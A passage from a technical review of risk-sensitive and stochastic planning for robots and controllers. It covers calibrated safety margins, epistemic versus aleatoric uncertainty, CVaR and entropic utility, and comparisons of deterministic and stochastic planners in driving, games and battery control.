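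An engineer who wants a particular failure rate can calibrate the setting on recorded outcomes. Iqbal and Kumar (2026), in *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?*, did this for simulated robots with weakened joints, extra loads or slippery feet, using the Go2 and a humanoid called H1. Each mission offered three routes and the option to decline. Their planner works as follows:

1. The damaged robot makes two short test walks on easy terrain.
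2. A statistical model compares the results with those of 200 other damaged robots, and predicts the chance of success and the travel time on each kind of terrain.
3. The planner multiplies the chances along each route. It takes the fastest route whose result is above 0.7 plus a safety margin, or declines if there is none.
4. The engineer sets the margin in advance, using 100 further robots. It is the smallest margin that keeps the rate of bad choices below a target.

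A route is a bad choice if its success rate, calculated by combining recorded trials, is below 0.7. To change the target, the engineer recalibrates the margin and leaves the predictive model unchanged.

The researchers compared this planner with a policy trained to imitate the best choice of route. With a larger margin, the planner could switch to a safer route, whereas the policy could only decline more missions. The table gives percentages of all missions.

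| Robot | Target | Bad choices: planner | Bad choices: policy | Declined: planner | Declined: policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2 | 10% | 5.9 | 8.2 | 6.9 | 8.7 |
| Go2 | 5% | 2.8 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 31.8 |
| Go2 | 2% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 11.7 | 60.7 |
| H1 | 10% | 9.4 | 10.3 | 22.3 | 32.4 |
| H1 | 5% | 4.1 | 4.5 | 36.4 | 56.6 |
| H1 | 2% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 59.9 | 81.8 |

The realised rates follow the targets but are mostly below them, partly because the calibration adds one imaginary robot that always chooses badly. With 100 real robots, a 2% target allows an average of only 1.02% bad choices among them. A target below about 1% would make the planner decline every mission, so stricter targets need more robots.

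The 5% target also allows more than 5% of accepted missions to be bad choices, because a declined mission counts as a correct choice. At this target, the H1 planner accepted 63.6% of missions, and about 6.4% of those were bad choices, compared with about 10.4% for the policy. The guarantee covers the choice of route but not falls, and it assumes that new robots resemble the calibration robots. The routes were combinations of separately recorded stretches, and no robot walked a whole route from end to end.

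Penalising bad routes during training made the policy decline fewer missions, but the best penalty changed with the target. On the Go2, the best penalty was 0.3 for a 10% target, 1 for 5% and 10 for 2%. Fixed penalties have the same weakness in a deterministic planner.

The planner's advantage may not come from planning itself. Iqbal and Kumar point out that a risk-conditioned policy could take the target as input and learn to switch routes on its own. Their policies did not receive the target, so the comparison shows that reusable predictions are useful to this planner, but not that adapting to changing risk requirements takes a model of outcomes.

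Calibration can also make the exact setting less critical. *SEVI* (2026), a method for safe learning on real robots, sets its thresholds for risk and uncertainty using 50 successful runs and 50 failures. Moving both thresholds by 20% changed the final success rate by less than 9 percentage points on every task. This helps an engineer who can't set them precisely, but it also means that small adjustments would give an operator little control. Since half of the calibration runs were failures by design, the thresholds separate safe actions from unsafe ones but don't correspond to any particular failure rate.

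### Who or what should choose the level

The right level of caution can change within a run, so several researchers have automated the choice. One rule lowers α as the robot approaches an obstacle. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the original network with this rule succeeded in 92.7% of easy runs and 74.0% of hard ones, almost the same as with α fixed at 1. Another rule, based on the spread of the worst predicted returns, did slightly worse. Neither rule can respond to a current that the sensors don't detect.

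Wang and colleagues train a policy that proposes a movement, a risk level and a safety margin at each moment. A small optimisation problem then finds the movement closest to the proposed one that meets the constraint set by that risk level and margin. They argue that a fixed cautious level can leave a robot in a dense crowd with no permitted movement, while a fixed lax level is unsafe. The designer still decides how much risk the robot takes, but indirectly, through the rewards used to train the policy to choose the levels.

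Zeng and Dixit used a bandit algorithm, which learns by trial which of several options gives the highest reward. It runs one policy for a short period, records the reward, and then picks the policy with the highest average reward plus a bonus for policies with few or variable results. It settled on PPO on flat ground and the α = 0.25 policy on the ramp, within about two minutes. The robot has to try the worse policies too, so this method suits machines that can survive a few falls.

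On turf, the bandit stopped choosing the policy for α = 0.05, which had the highest success rate, and split its choices between the other two. It was working correctly, because it maximises average reward and the safest policy earned the least. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge this limitation. In effect, a risk-neutral algorithm was choosing how cautious the robot should be, overriding the preference for caution that the low α was meant to express.

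An operator can consider who is nearby and how serious a fall would be, but can predict little about the robot's behavior from a setting such as α = 0.2 or a Wang parameter of 1.5. Operators need success rates and times measured at each risk level on terrain like that ahead. An engineer can combine human and automatic selection by letting the algorithm choose only among levels that meet a minimum success rate. With a minimum of 80% on turf, the bandit could have chosen only α = 0.05.

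## Random outcomes and errors in the model

The 10% chance of a collision on the short delivery route could have two explanations. In one, a pedestrian steps into the road at random on one trip in ten, which is aleatoric uncertainty. In the other, the route passes under a low bridge and, judging from the map, there is a 10% chance that the vehicle doesn't fit, which is epistemic uncertainty. For a single trip, both cases have the same return distribution, so they get the same score under every risk measure.

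Over ten trips the two cases come apart. The table shows the mean total return, assuming that the vehicle survives a collision.

| Plan for ten trips | Random pedestrian | Low bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Long route every time | 50 | 50 |
| Short route every time | 70 | 70 |
| Short route until a collision, then long | 63 | 92.5 |
| Pay 1 to measure the bridge, then choose | 69 | 94 |

One trip or one measurement is enough to remove the uncertainty about the bridge, but neither helps predict what the pedestrian will do. An operator worried about pedestrians has to accept the risk, slow down or take another road.

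The planner also has to sample random outcomes and model errors differently. When it simulates ten trips, it should draw the bridge's height once and keep it for all ten, which gives the total a standard deviation of 90. If it instead draws a new height before every trip, as it should for the pedestrian, it gets 28, which is too low.

### Separating chance from ignorance

The usual way to measure epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble, which is a set of models fitted to the same task from different random starting points or samples of the data. Where the data settle the answer, the models should agree. Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues (2026), in *WIMLE*, split an ensemble's spread with a standard identity:

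total variance = variance of the models' means + average variance within the models.

The first term is epistemic and the second is aleatoric. Here are three ensembles of ten models for the short route, all with an average collision chance of 10%.

| Collision chance in the models | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in all ten | 0 | 81 |
| 0% in five, 20% in five | 9 | 72 |
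| 0% in nine, 100% in one | 81 | 0 |

A Bayesian posterior does the same with a weight on each possible model. Suppose an engineer's initial belief about the collision chance carries as much evidence as about ten trips, one of them with a collision. The epistemic part of the variance is 7.4. After 100 more trips, ten of them with a collision, it falls to 0.7, while the total variance stays at 81.

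The split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is partly a matter of choice. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) uses a different formula for ensembles that predict whole return distributions. It compares the models at each quantile and averages the disagreement. For the ensemble in the middle row, this gives 45 epistemic and 36 aleatoric instead of 9 and 72. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that the label depends on the modelling assumptions. Disagreement between the models is epistemic if an engineer thinks one of them is right but doesn't know which, and aleatoric if the engineer treats the whole ensemble as a single predictor.

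Some uses of uncertainty estimates don't require separating random outcomes from model errors. Aghabozorgi and colleagues give each simulated training example a weight of 1/(σ + 1), where σ is the total standard deviation, because both kinds of uncertainty make an example less informative. Their method solved 8 of 14 simulated humanoid tasks, compared with 5 for the best competitor.

Agreement within an ensemble also doesn't prove that the models are right, since they may share a mistake. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this matters more in control than in ordinary prediction. A policy is optimized for high predicted returns, so it tends to exploit errors that make those predictions too high. Where the models disagree, the book suggests planning conservatively, simulating fewer steps ahead or collecting more real data.

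A policy trained with an unknown quantity drawn once per simulated run can adapt poorly if the real quantity changes. Mueller, Akkari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity*, studied an investor who doesn't know an asset's average return. If that average stays fixed during each training run, the policy estimates it with growing confidence. When the researchers switched the average from high to low partway through a test, this policy was slow to reduce its investment. A policy trained with a drifting average reacted much faster and finished with higher total utility. Drawing the quantity once per run therefore suits quantities that mostly stay constant, such as the properties of a bridge, better than those that drift, such as average market returns.

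### The case for epistemic risk in driving

Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2020) argue in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that epistemic risk deserves more attention than aleatoric risk, especially in applications such as autonomous driving, where they consider the systems nearly deterministic. A car's response to the steering wheel involves little chance, but a controller may not yet have learned it.

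They compare two objectives. The first applies an exponential utility to the return of every run, then averages over runs and models. The second finds each model's mean return, applies the utility to those means, and averages over the models. Converted to entropic utility at β = −0.1, the scores for the short route are:

| Collision chance in the models | Utility of every return | Utility of each model's mean |
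|---|---|---|
| 10% in all ten | −0.7 | 7.0 |
| 0% in five, 20% in five | −0.7 | 6.6 |
| 0% in nine, 100% in one | −0.7 | −0.7 |

The first objective averages over the models as well as over chance, so it responds to both kinds of uncertainty, as the last row shows, but it can't separate them. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis describe it as sensitive only to chance, which appears to be a mistake. The controller that misses epistemic risk is one that plans with a single best-guess model. If that model is deterministic, β has no effect.

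The second objective makes sense for an operator who will make many trips. The effects of random pedestrians average out over a thousand deliveries, but a wrong belief about the bridge causes the same damage every time until someone corrects it. An operator making only one trip has no such reason to ignore the pedestrians.

The experiments used two small test problems, neither of which involved driving. In the first, an agent moves along a chain of states and sometimes falls back to the start. All the methods found the same behaviour when the environment stayed the same, but only the epistemic method found a good risk-averse policy when the researchers drew a new environment for each run without telling the agent which one it was in. This supports using the method when the agent remains uncertain about its environment, but provides little evidence about how much of the risk in driving is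 epistemic.

Their description of driving as "nearly deterministic" is fair for a car on an empty road, but not at a busy junction, where other road users behave unpredictably. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) attributes random outcomes in interactive driving to this unpredictability. Its ensemble measures the two kinds of uncertainty separately, and its objective uses CVaR to suppress rare bad outcomes.

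### Risk aversion as distrust of the model

An operator might set a negative β because they trust the 10% figure and dislike collisions, or because they care only about the mean but suspect that the model is wrong. Entropic utility suits both cases because it equals the minimum, over altered models, of the mean return plus a penalty for the altered model's distance from the original. rsVAC relies on this identity, which can be proved in a few lines.

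Let p be the model's distribution of returns and q any altered version of it. The KL divergence between them is

KL(q, p) = Σ q(x) log[q(x)/p(x)].

Now construct a particular pessimistic model q* by multiplying each probability p(x) by exp(βx) and rescaling so that the results add up to one. Writing out KL(q, q*) and rearranging gives, for any q and any negative β,

E_q[X] + (1/|β|) KL(q, p) = U(X) + (1/|β|) KL(q, q*).

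A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The left side is therefore smallest when q = q*, where it equals U(X).

For the short route at β = −0.1, q* is the pessimistic model found earlier, so the controller acts as if the chance of failure were 69% instead of 10%. For the gamble, the chance of winning falls from 20% to 1.2% under q*. The long route is unchanged because it has no random outcomes.

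*Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues, 2025) relates the identity to robust control, in which an engineer sets a maximum distance and plans for the worst model within it. A maximum of 1.004 produces the same 69% on the short route. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) shows a similar equivalence for decisions over many steps.

An engineer can therefore check β against the evidence. If the 10% estimate comes from ten collisions in 100 recorded trips, the data are compatible with a true chance of roughly 5% to 18%. At β = −0.02, the pessimistic model has a 17% chance of a collision, which is within that range. At β = −0.1, the chance is 69%, which is far outside it. Doubt about the estimate alone can't justify that much caution, so the operator would also have to dislike the loss itself.

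Risk aversion protects against wrong probabilities in the model, but not against a danger that the model leaves out or greatly underestimates. Bhole and colleagues allow only altered models that keep every zero-probability outcome at zero, since any other model has an infinite KL divergence from the original. If the model leaves out the bridge, no value of β will add it. Very small probabilities are nearly as bad. If the model puts the chance of a collision at 0.1%, the pessimistic version at β = −0.1 raises it to only 2%, so the controller takes the short route even if the true chance is 10%.

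### Driving fast with fewer crashes

An ensemble can partly fill this gap, since one model may include a danger that the others omit. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) used this idea to teach a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast off-road. It trains several networks to predict the distribution of returns without simulating future states, pools their predictions and chooses actions with a high CVaR.

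Pooling the networks' predictions before computing CVaR makes the controller respond to disagreement between them. Suppose one network puts the chance of a collision on the short route at 0% and another at 20%. At α = 0.1, their separate CVaRs are 10 and −20, which average −5. The pooled distribution has a 10% chance of a collision, so its CVaR is −20. Just before one simulated rollover, only one network predicted the failure, and the mean prediction stayed high while the CVaR dropped sharply.

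RACER also starts with a low speed limit and raises it only when doing so improves the CVaR. An extra training term makes the networks less certain about actions beyond the current limit.

On the real car, RACER had two failures during training, both at low speed, and reached 3.32 m/s. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard risk-neutral method, had four failures and reached 2.92 m/s. These counts are too small to prove much. The simulations are more informative because they include five training runs for each version on flat ground, on bumpy ground and with the HalfCheetah runner.

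| Method | Flat: failures | Flat: speed | Bumpy: failures | Bumpy: speed | Cheetah: failures | Cheetah: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287 | 5.87 | 363 | 4.23 | 152 | 7.67 |
| RACER without epistemic uncertainty | 122 | 6.10 | 165 | 4.60 | 23 | 9.49 |
| RACER without rising limits | 108 | 6.92 | 152 | 4.67 | 26 | 9.35 |
| RACER | 69 | 6.81 | 100 | 4.59 | 11 | 9.61 |

When the researchers removed the epistemic part, at least three quarters of the reduction in failures remained. Adding it back still cut the remaining failures by 39% to 52%, but had no clear effect on final speed on bumpy ground.

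The cautious learner ended up faster. Stachowicz and Levine suggest that this is because frequent crashes distort the networks' estimates, so a controller that crashes less learns better. When converted to the convention used here, α values near 0.1 improved performance over the risk-neutral setting, but values of 0.05 and below reduced it dramatically.

### When uncertainty points away from danger

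Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about model uncertainty. A simulated robot had to cross a 10-metre-square arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, using a laser range finder (lidar). At each step, the planner used a learned model to compare 50 action sequences. Wang changed only the risk penalty and ran 200 trials at each setting.

One penalty was the disagreement between predictions of the robot's next state, the standard measure of model uncertainty. The other three were the shortest predicted lidar distance to an obstacle, the predicted time to a collision, and the output of a small network trained on records of past collisions. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

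| Weight on the penalty | Model uncertainty | Collision network | Time to collision | Shortest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 1 | 30 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 5 | 34 | 14 | 11 | 1 |

Wang's explanation is that the model was uncertain in the wrong places. Across about 50,000 states, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11. Near moving obstacles it was slightly negative (−0.06), because the model could predict an obstacle's movement fairly well once the robot had seen it. Uncertainty was higher in open areas with little training data. The penalty therefore pushed the robot out of open space and into narrow gaps that the model could predict.

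The rise from 26% to 34% is weaker evidence than it looks. If the runs were independent and the penalty had no effect, a gap that large would still arise about 8% of the time. Wang used the same starting situations for every penalty but reports no test of this gap. The evidence is much clearer that the uncertainty penalty did not help and the other three did.

The comparison also favors the distance penalty. Apart from the risk penalty, the planner's cost included only the distance to the goal and a small penalty for effort, so nothing else in it directly discouraged collisions. The distance penalty did so using the obstacles' current positions. Since a collision is by definition a very short distance to an obstacle, it is unsurprising that this signal predicted collisions perfectly. The experiment shows that uncertainty can't replace a collision cost, but it doesn't show what uncertainty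 adds to a planner that already has one.

Wang proposes basing risk penalties on measured outcomes or, where outcomes can't be measured directly, on a network trained on past failures. Before using any signal, an engineer should test how well it predicts recorded failures and reject it if its correlation with them is below 0.3. Wang limits the claim to tasks with hidden variables and abrupt costs, and says uncertainty penalties behave more sensibly in smooth, fully observed tasks.

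The study also found that better predictions did not lead to better control. Increasing the training data from 25 runs to 400 cut one model's prediction error by a factor of 3.4 but left collisions at about 14%. Wang suggests that hidden variables cause similar errors in every candidate plan. An error that shifts all the plans' scores by the same amount doesn't change which plan scores best.

### When optimism helps

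In *On Surprising Effects of Risk-Aware Domain Randomization*, Esteban, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a task in which cautious planning did badly. A simulated ball had to push a T-shaped block into position. The exact friction, masses, contact properties and motor strength were unknown to the planner, so it tried each of 128 plans in up to 64 randomly drawn versions of the physics and scored the plan by its average, worst or best result.

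Over 20 trials, the best-case planner had the lowest or nearly the lowest cost, the worst-case planner generally did worst, and the average planner came in between. The worst-case planner often stalled, and it got worse as the number of versions rose. Part of that decline may come from the scoring rule, since the worst of 64 results is a more pessimistic score than the worst of four.

The researchers explain that most random plans never touch the block usefully. If one plan has a cost of 1, 8 or 9 depending on the physics, and another always has a cost of 4, the worst-case planner picks the second, which achieves little. The best-case planner picks the first because it might make good contact. If that plan misses, the planner tries again from the new position. The researchers call the work "extremely preliminary" because it covers one task and one planning algorithm.

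In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning-Augmented Model Predictive Control*, Li and Lee (2026) found that caution worked better in a simulated chemical reactor. Their controller plans three steps ahead and estimates the later costs with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that gives each estimate a standard deviation. The standard deviation is larger far from the training data. The controller adds κ standard deviations to the estimated cost, so κ = 3 is cautious and κ = −3 is optimistic.

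The controller alternated between collecting data and updating its estimates. The table shows its tracking error as a fraction of ordinary MPC's, averaged over five random seeds.

| κ | Mean error | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| −3 | 0.71 | 0.28 |

These figures measure how long each controller improved without a setback. Li and Lee screened out worse policies only at κ = 3, but they scored the other runs at the end of their first unbroken series of improvements, which is much the same stopping rule. Later recoveries did not count. With one seed, κ = 0 eventually reached an error of 0.39 (in absolute units), below the 0.47 for κ = 3. The results are good evidence that caution made learning steadier, but weaker evidence that it led to the best controller.

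The standard deviation here also measures uncertainty about the average future cost, not the randomness of the reactor. Li and Lee suggest that the optimistic controller may have favoured regions with little data, where its estimates were less reliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns about this tendency to exploit a model's errors.

### What could reconcile the results

The clearest difference between RACER and Wang's experiment is that RACER's networks gave different estimates of the return, which included the consequences of a crash, whereas Wang's models gave different predictions of the robot's next state. The factor exp(βx) in the pessimistic model gives more weight to outcomes with low returns, and CVaR is also based on the worst ones. A penalty on uncertainty in predicted states has no such weighting, so a metre of uncertainty about the robot's position adds the same penalty in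 open space as beside a wall.

The consequences of a failed attempt also matter, including whether another attempt is possible. A missed push briefly delays the ball, while a rollover ends the car's run. In the low-bridge example, a risk-neutral operator making one trip should try the short route only if the penalty for a collision is less than 40. With ten trips to make, the limit rises to 445, because the first trip shows whether the vehicle fits. The higher limit applies only if the vehicle can still make the remaining trips after a collision.

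The block and reactor results are harder to reconcile, since neither task involved a catastrophe. Perhaps every version of the block's physics was plausible, and the planner corrected its mistakes at the next step. In the reactor, optimism relied on a learned estimate that could be badly wrong, and the resulting policy controlled whole simulated runs before the next update.

These explanations fit the results, but none of the experiments tested them against each other. A useful test would be to add a collision cost to the planner in Wang's arena and compare using the mean cost across the ensemble with using its CVaR. If CVaR reduced collisions, the problem would be the penalty on disagreement about states. If it didn't, the models probably all fail to predict the hidden obstacles, and a more cautious α would not help.

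## Stochastic and deterministic planners compared

A risk-averse stochastic planner can outperform a deterministic one for two reasons. It may make better decisions because it accounts for variation in outcomes, or it may give up some average return to avoid the worst outcomes. To separate these reasons, an experiment also needs a risk-neutral stochastic planner, which simulates the same futures as the risk-averse one but maximises the mean return. The gap between the deterministic and risk-neutral planners then measures the benefit of modelling chance, and the gap between the two stochastic planners measures the effect of the risk preference.

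All three planners should have the same forecasts, constraints, computing time and opportunities to replan, and should face the same random events. The deterministic planner should also get the reserves and safety margins that an engineer would normally give it. Few published comparisons meet all these conditions. The RAPTOR experiments, for example, compared risk-neutral planners with risk-averse ones, which shows the effect of β but not the benefit of modelling chance.

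### The value of the stochastic solution

Operations researchers measure the benefit of modelling chance with the value of the stochastic solution, which John Birge introduced in 1982. It is

mean return of the best stochastic plan − mean return of the plan made for the mean forecast.

Both means are averages over all the possible outcomes, even though the forecast-based plan ignored them.

Suppose a shop buys stock at 6 per unit, sells it at 10 and throws away whatever is left. Demand will be 50 or 150 with equal probability. A deterministic planner replaces demand with its mean of 100, so it orders 100 units and predicts a profit of 400. The shop makes 400 if demand is 150 but loses 100 if demand is 50, so its average profit is 150. A stochastic planner considers both possible demands. Each unit beyond the first 50 sells only half the time, so it brings in 5 on average but costs 6. The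 planner therefore orders 50 units, and the shop makes 200 in either case. The difference in average profit, 200 − 150 = 50, is called the value of the stochastic solution.

The table adds a planner that maximises CVaR at α = 0.5, and a second case in which stock costs 4 per unit.

| Unit cost | Planner | Order | Profit, low demand | Profit, high demand | Mean profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Deterministic | 100 | −100 | 400 | 150 |
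| 6 | Risk-neutral | 50 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 6 | CVaR | 50 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 4 | Deterministic | 100 | 100 | 600 | 350 |
| 4 | Risk-neutral | 150 | −100 | 900 | 400 |
| 4 | CVaR | 50 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

At a unit cost of 6, the CVaR planner earns 50 more on average than the deterministic one and never loses money. The risk-neutral planner places the same order, so the higher profit is not due to caution. At a unit cost of 4, the CVaR planner earns 50 less than the deterministic planner and 100 less than the risk-neutral one, so comparing it only with the deterministic planner understates the profit lost to caution.

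The value of the stochastic solution can't be negative if the stochastic planner's probabilities are correct and it finds the best plan, because it could always have chosen the deterministic planner's order. This value also can't exceed the gap between the deterministic planner and one given the future demand in advance. At a unit cost of 6, a shop that knew the demand in advance would average 400, so the gap is 250, and modelling chance closes a fifth of it. An engineer can estimate this gap from past records before building a stochastic planner, and if the gap is small, the work isn't worthwhile.

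The value of the stochastic solution also depends on whether the shop can correct its order. If the supplier took back unsold stock at full price and delivered extra units immediately, the deterministic planner's order would also lead to an average profit of 400. The value of the stochastic solution would then be zero, although demand would be just as uncertain.

### When replanning is enough

In 2004 a program called FF-Replan won the first international competition for probabilistic planners, although it barely used the probabilities. It replaced each random action with a deterministic one that always had the most likely outcome, and passed the simplified problem to FF, a fast deterministic planner. It then followed FF's plan until an action had an unexpected outcome, and planned again from the new state. Planning for every outcome takes far more computation, which is a serious handicap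 on large problems with a time limit.

Little and Thiébaux (2007) argued in *Probabilistic Planning vs. Replanning* that taking probability into account gave a planner little advantage on many of the competition's problems. A replanner does well when mistakes only delay it from reaching the goal. They called a problem "probabilistically interesting" if it had more than one way to reach the goal, at least one random action that left the goal reachable after different outcomes, and some action that reduced the chance of ever being able to take another useful one.

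One example is a person stranded on a roof after the ladder has fallen. Climbing down without it takes one step but has a 40% chance of a fatal fall. Calling for someone to put the ladder back and then climbing down takes two steps and always works. A planner that assumes the most likely outcome is certain treats both plans as successful and picks the shorter one. That plan fails 40% of the time, and replanning is impossible after a fatal fall.

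If the climber landed safely back on the roof after each failed attempt, climbing without the ladder would be sensible, because it would take 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67 steps on average, compared with two for getting help. The two versions have the same probabilities and the same deterministic plan, and differ only in the consequence of failure.

### Planning in games

MuZero is a game-playing program that learns a model of its environment and uses it to search for good moves. The model is deterministic, so it predicts one next state for each action in a given state. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports that MuZero matched the best planning programs in Go and chess, and beat the best methods without a model on Atari video games. Go and chess have no random events, but an Atari game can look random to a program whose only input is the screen.

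MuZero copes with such games partly because it also learns to predict the average return from each predicted state. This average accounts for chance, even though the model has no branches for different outcomes. MuZero also searches again before each move, so it can respond to events its model did not predict.

*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows that a search that continues past a random event can still go wrong. In its example, an agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest, where it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly loses 0.5, and running away earns 0. The best policy in the forest is to hug only the teddy, which earns 0.5 on average, so the agent should stay at home.

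Now suppose the agent learns a model that predicts the reward from its actions alone, without representing which bear it met. In past visits it hugged 90% of the teddies and 10% of the grizzlies, so 90% of its hugs involved a teddy, and the average reward for a hug was 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85. The model therefore predicts 0.85 for the plan "visit the forest, then hug", which is higher than the reward for staying at home. But the average was high because the agent looked at each bear before deciding whether to hug it. An agent that committed to hugging before it saw the bear would earn only 0.25 on average.

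Searching deeper can make this error worse. Suppose the agent has always hugged teddies and run from grizzlies. If its search stops as soon as it enters the forest, the agent uses the learned average return of 0.5, which is correct. If it searches one action further, it finds that hugging has always earned 1 and prefers the forest.

Rezende and colleagues name MuZero as a model of this kind. Its Atari results are consistent with the problem but don't prove it. MuZero's developers trained it on Atari with 50 simulations per search. Its playing strength there increased with search length up to 100 simulations and then fell slightly, whereas in Go it kept improving with much longer searches. The developers attribute the difference to a less accurate model in Atari, but that inaccuracy could have several causes.

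This can be fixed by having the model sample the bear before the agent chooses an action. Stochastic MuZero (Antonoglou et al.) does something similar by adding chance nodes to the search. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (Wang, Guo et al., 2026) describes the structure. An action first leads to an "afterstate", such as the board after the player's move but before a new piece appears, and the model then assigns a probability to each possible next state.

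Stochastic MuZero clearly outscored ordinary MuZero at 2048, a game in which the player slides numbered tiles around a 4-by-4 grid to merge them. After every move, a new tile appears in a random empty cell. Stochastic MuZero also did better at backgammon, where it matched the strong program GNU Backgammon, and it played Go equally well. Neither program has a risk setting, and they differ little apart from how they plan, so these results are a good comparison of deterministic and risk-neutral stochastic planning.

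When the probabilities are known, a planner that uses them can score higher than one that learns a model of chance. *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (Guei, 2023) reports that Stochastic MuZero scored about 510,000, while Guei's own program averaged 625,377 with a simpler learned evaluation of the board and a search that used the game's actual tile probabilities.

### Trading electricity with a battery

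Batteries are a convenient test for planners because an operator must decide when to charge before knowing future prices and demand. *Control-Oriented Scenario Tree Construction through Reinforcement Learning* (Pavirani, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) simulated a battery used to buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. At each step, the controller received between 10 and 300 sampled price paths for the next six steps. The deterministic controller averaged the paths into one forecast. The other controllers grouped them into scenario trees with up to six final branches and penalised a high CVaR of cost. In the new method, a neural network learned to build the trees that led to the most profit.

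The table shows results over 200 simulated price histories. The times include building the tree and solving the planning problem, but not sampling the prices.

| Controller | Price paths | Time per decision | Mean profit | Mean of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single forecast | 10 | Under 4 ms | 1,235 | 278 |
| Learned tree | 10 | About 65 ms | 1,434 | 524 |
| Single forecast | 300 | Under 4 ms | 1,615 | 585 |
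| Learned tree | 300 | About 1,350 ms | 1,638 | 678 |

With ten price paths each, the learned tree earned 16% more than the deterministic controller, which plans on a single forecast averaged from the paths. However, the two controllers had equal samples but not equal computing time. Averaging 300 paths takes almost no time, and the deterministic controller that did so beat the ten-path tree on both measures. The deterministic controller is therefore the better choice when sampling takes little computation and decision time is short. With 300 paths and more than a second per decision, the learned tree had almost the same mean profit as the deterministic controller but did 16% better in the worst tenth of cases. It also made a profit in every price history, earning at least 308 regardless of the number of paths. The deterministic controller's worst result was a loss of 317 with ten paths and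 a profit of 17 with 300.

Every tree controller in the experiment was risk-averse, so the results don't show how much of this protection came from modelling chance and how much from the CVaR penalty. Even trees that grouped the price paths at random had better results in the worst tenth of cases than the single forecast, with the same number of paths. A risk-neutral tree would have shown whether branching alone was enough.

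Pavirani and colleagues attribute the similar mean profits to profit being linear in price, so planning on the mean forecast approaches the best result as the forecast improves. This holds for a schedule fixed in advance, but a controller that can wait may do better. Suppose a full battery can sell for 10 now, for either 0 or 18 in an hour with equal probability, or for 5 an hour after that. The mean forecast for the next hour is 9, so a deterministic planner sells now. A planner that waits sells at 18 if the price rises and at 5 otherwise, averaging 11.5. The results suggest that such opportunities were worth little in this market, or that the small risk-averse trees did not capture them.

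### Other battery controllers

At a battery-swapping station, drivers exchange empty batteries for charged ones, and the station uses the waiting batteries to buy and sell electricity. *Battery-Swapping Station Operation Under Forecast Uncertainty* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) simulated one for 120 days. The stochastic controller minimised the average cost over 200 scenarios of prices and demand, including a penalty for running out of charged batteries. It had no risk measure, so the comparison isolates the benefit of modelling uncertainty. The table shows results with two forecasting methods, and its costs exclude the shortage penalty.

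| Forecast | Controller | Hours with a shortage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Deterministic | 216 | 11,523 |
| Less accurate | Stochastic | 1 | 12,116 |
| More accurate | Deterministic | 135 | 11,169 |
| More accurate | Stochastic | 26 | 11,032 |

With the more accurate forecast, the stochastic controller had 81% fewer hours with a shortage than the deterministic one, and its cost was 137 (1.2%) lower. A controller that knew the next 24 hours would have had no shortages and a cost of 9,216, so the stochastic controller closed only 7% of the cost gap between the deterministic controller and perfect foresight. Switching to the better forecast had saved the deterministic controller 354, more than twice as much as adding scenarios.

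With the less accurate forecast, the stochastic controller almost eliminated shortages but cost 5% more than the deterministic one. The scenarios covered such a wide range of demand that the station kept its batteries charged and hardly traded. Whether the extra cost is worthwhile depends on how much a shortage costs the station.

A simple reserve might have helped the deterministic controller just as much. In a separate test with 21 batteries, setting one aside for drivers reduced the stochastic controller's shortages from 36 hours to none and lowered its cost. Guo and colleagues don't report the deterministic controller's shortages with the same reserve.

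*Learning Control Policies from Heterogeneous Multi-Horizon Time Series* (Yin, Tanjavooru and colleagues, 2026) simulated batteries at five industrial sites for a year and found that scenarios made less difference. A deterministic controller that used averages of recent days as its forecast achieved 34% to 62% of the best possible savings, depending on the site. A stochastic controller with nine scenarios achieved 34% to 67%. It had to choose one battery schedule for all nine scenarios, so it could not account for the chance to react later. The two controllers also used different battery models, so the small difference between them may not come from the scenarios.

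The best controller in that study was a neural network that did no planning at run time. It had learned to imitate schedules calculated with full knowledge of past data, and it achieved 62% to 77%. At two of the sites it beat a controller with perfect short-term forecasts. The researchers explain that the short-term controller had to use up its stored energy before the end of each planning period, whereas the network had learned to hold energy for later price peaks. At those sites, the short horizon reduced performance more than uncertainty about the next few hours did.

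Nespoli and Medici (2025), in *Robust Rule-Based Sizing and Control of Batteries for Peak Shaving Applications*, came closer to a three-way comparison. They used records from 100 electricity meters in Portugal and tried to reduce peaks in demand, for which customers pay an extra charge. A deterministic MPC controller planned against a 24-hour forecast. Two other controllers used a simple rule, with three adjustable numbers, to discharge the battery when demand was high relative to recent demand. Nespoli and Medici tuned one rule to minimise the average daily peak and the other to minimise the average of the worst 5% of daily peaks in each month.

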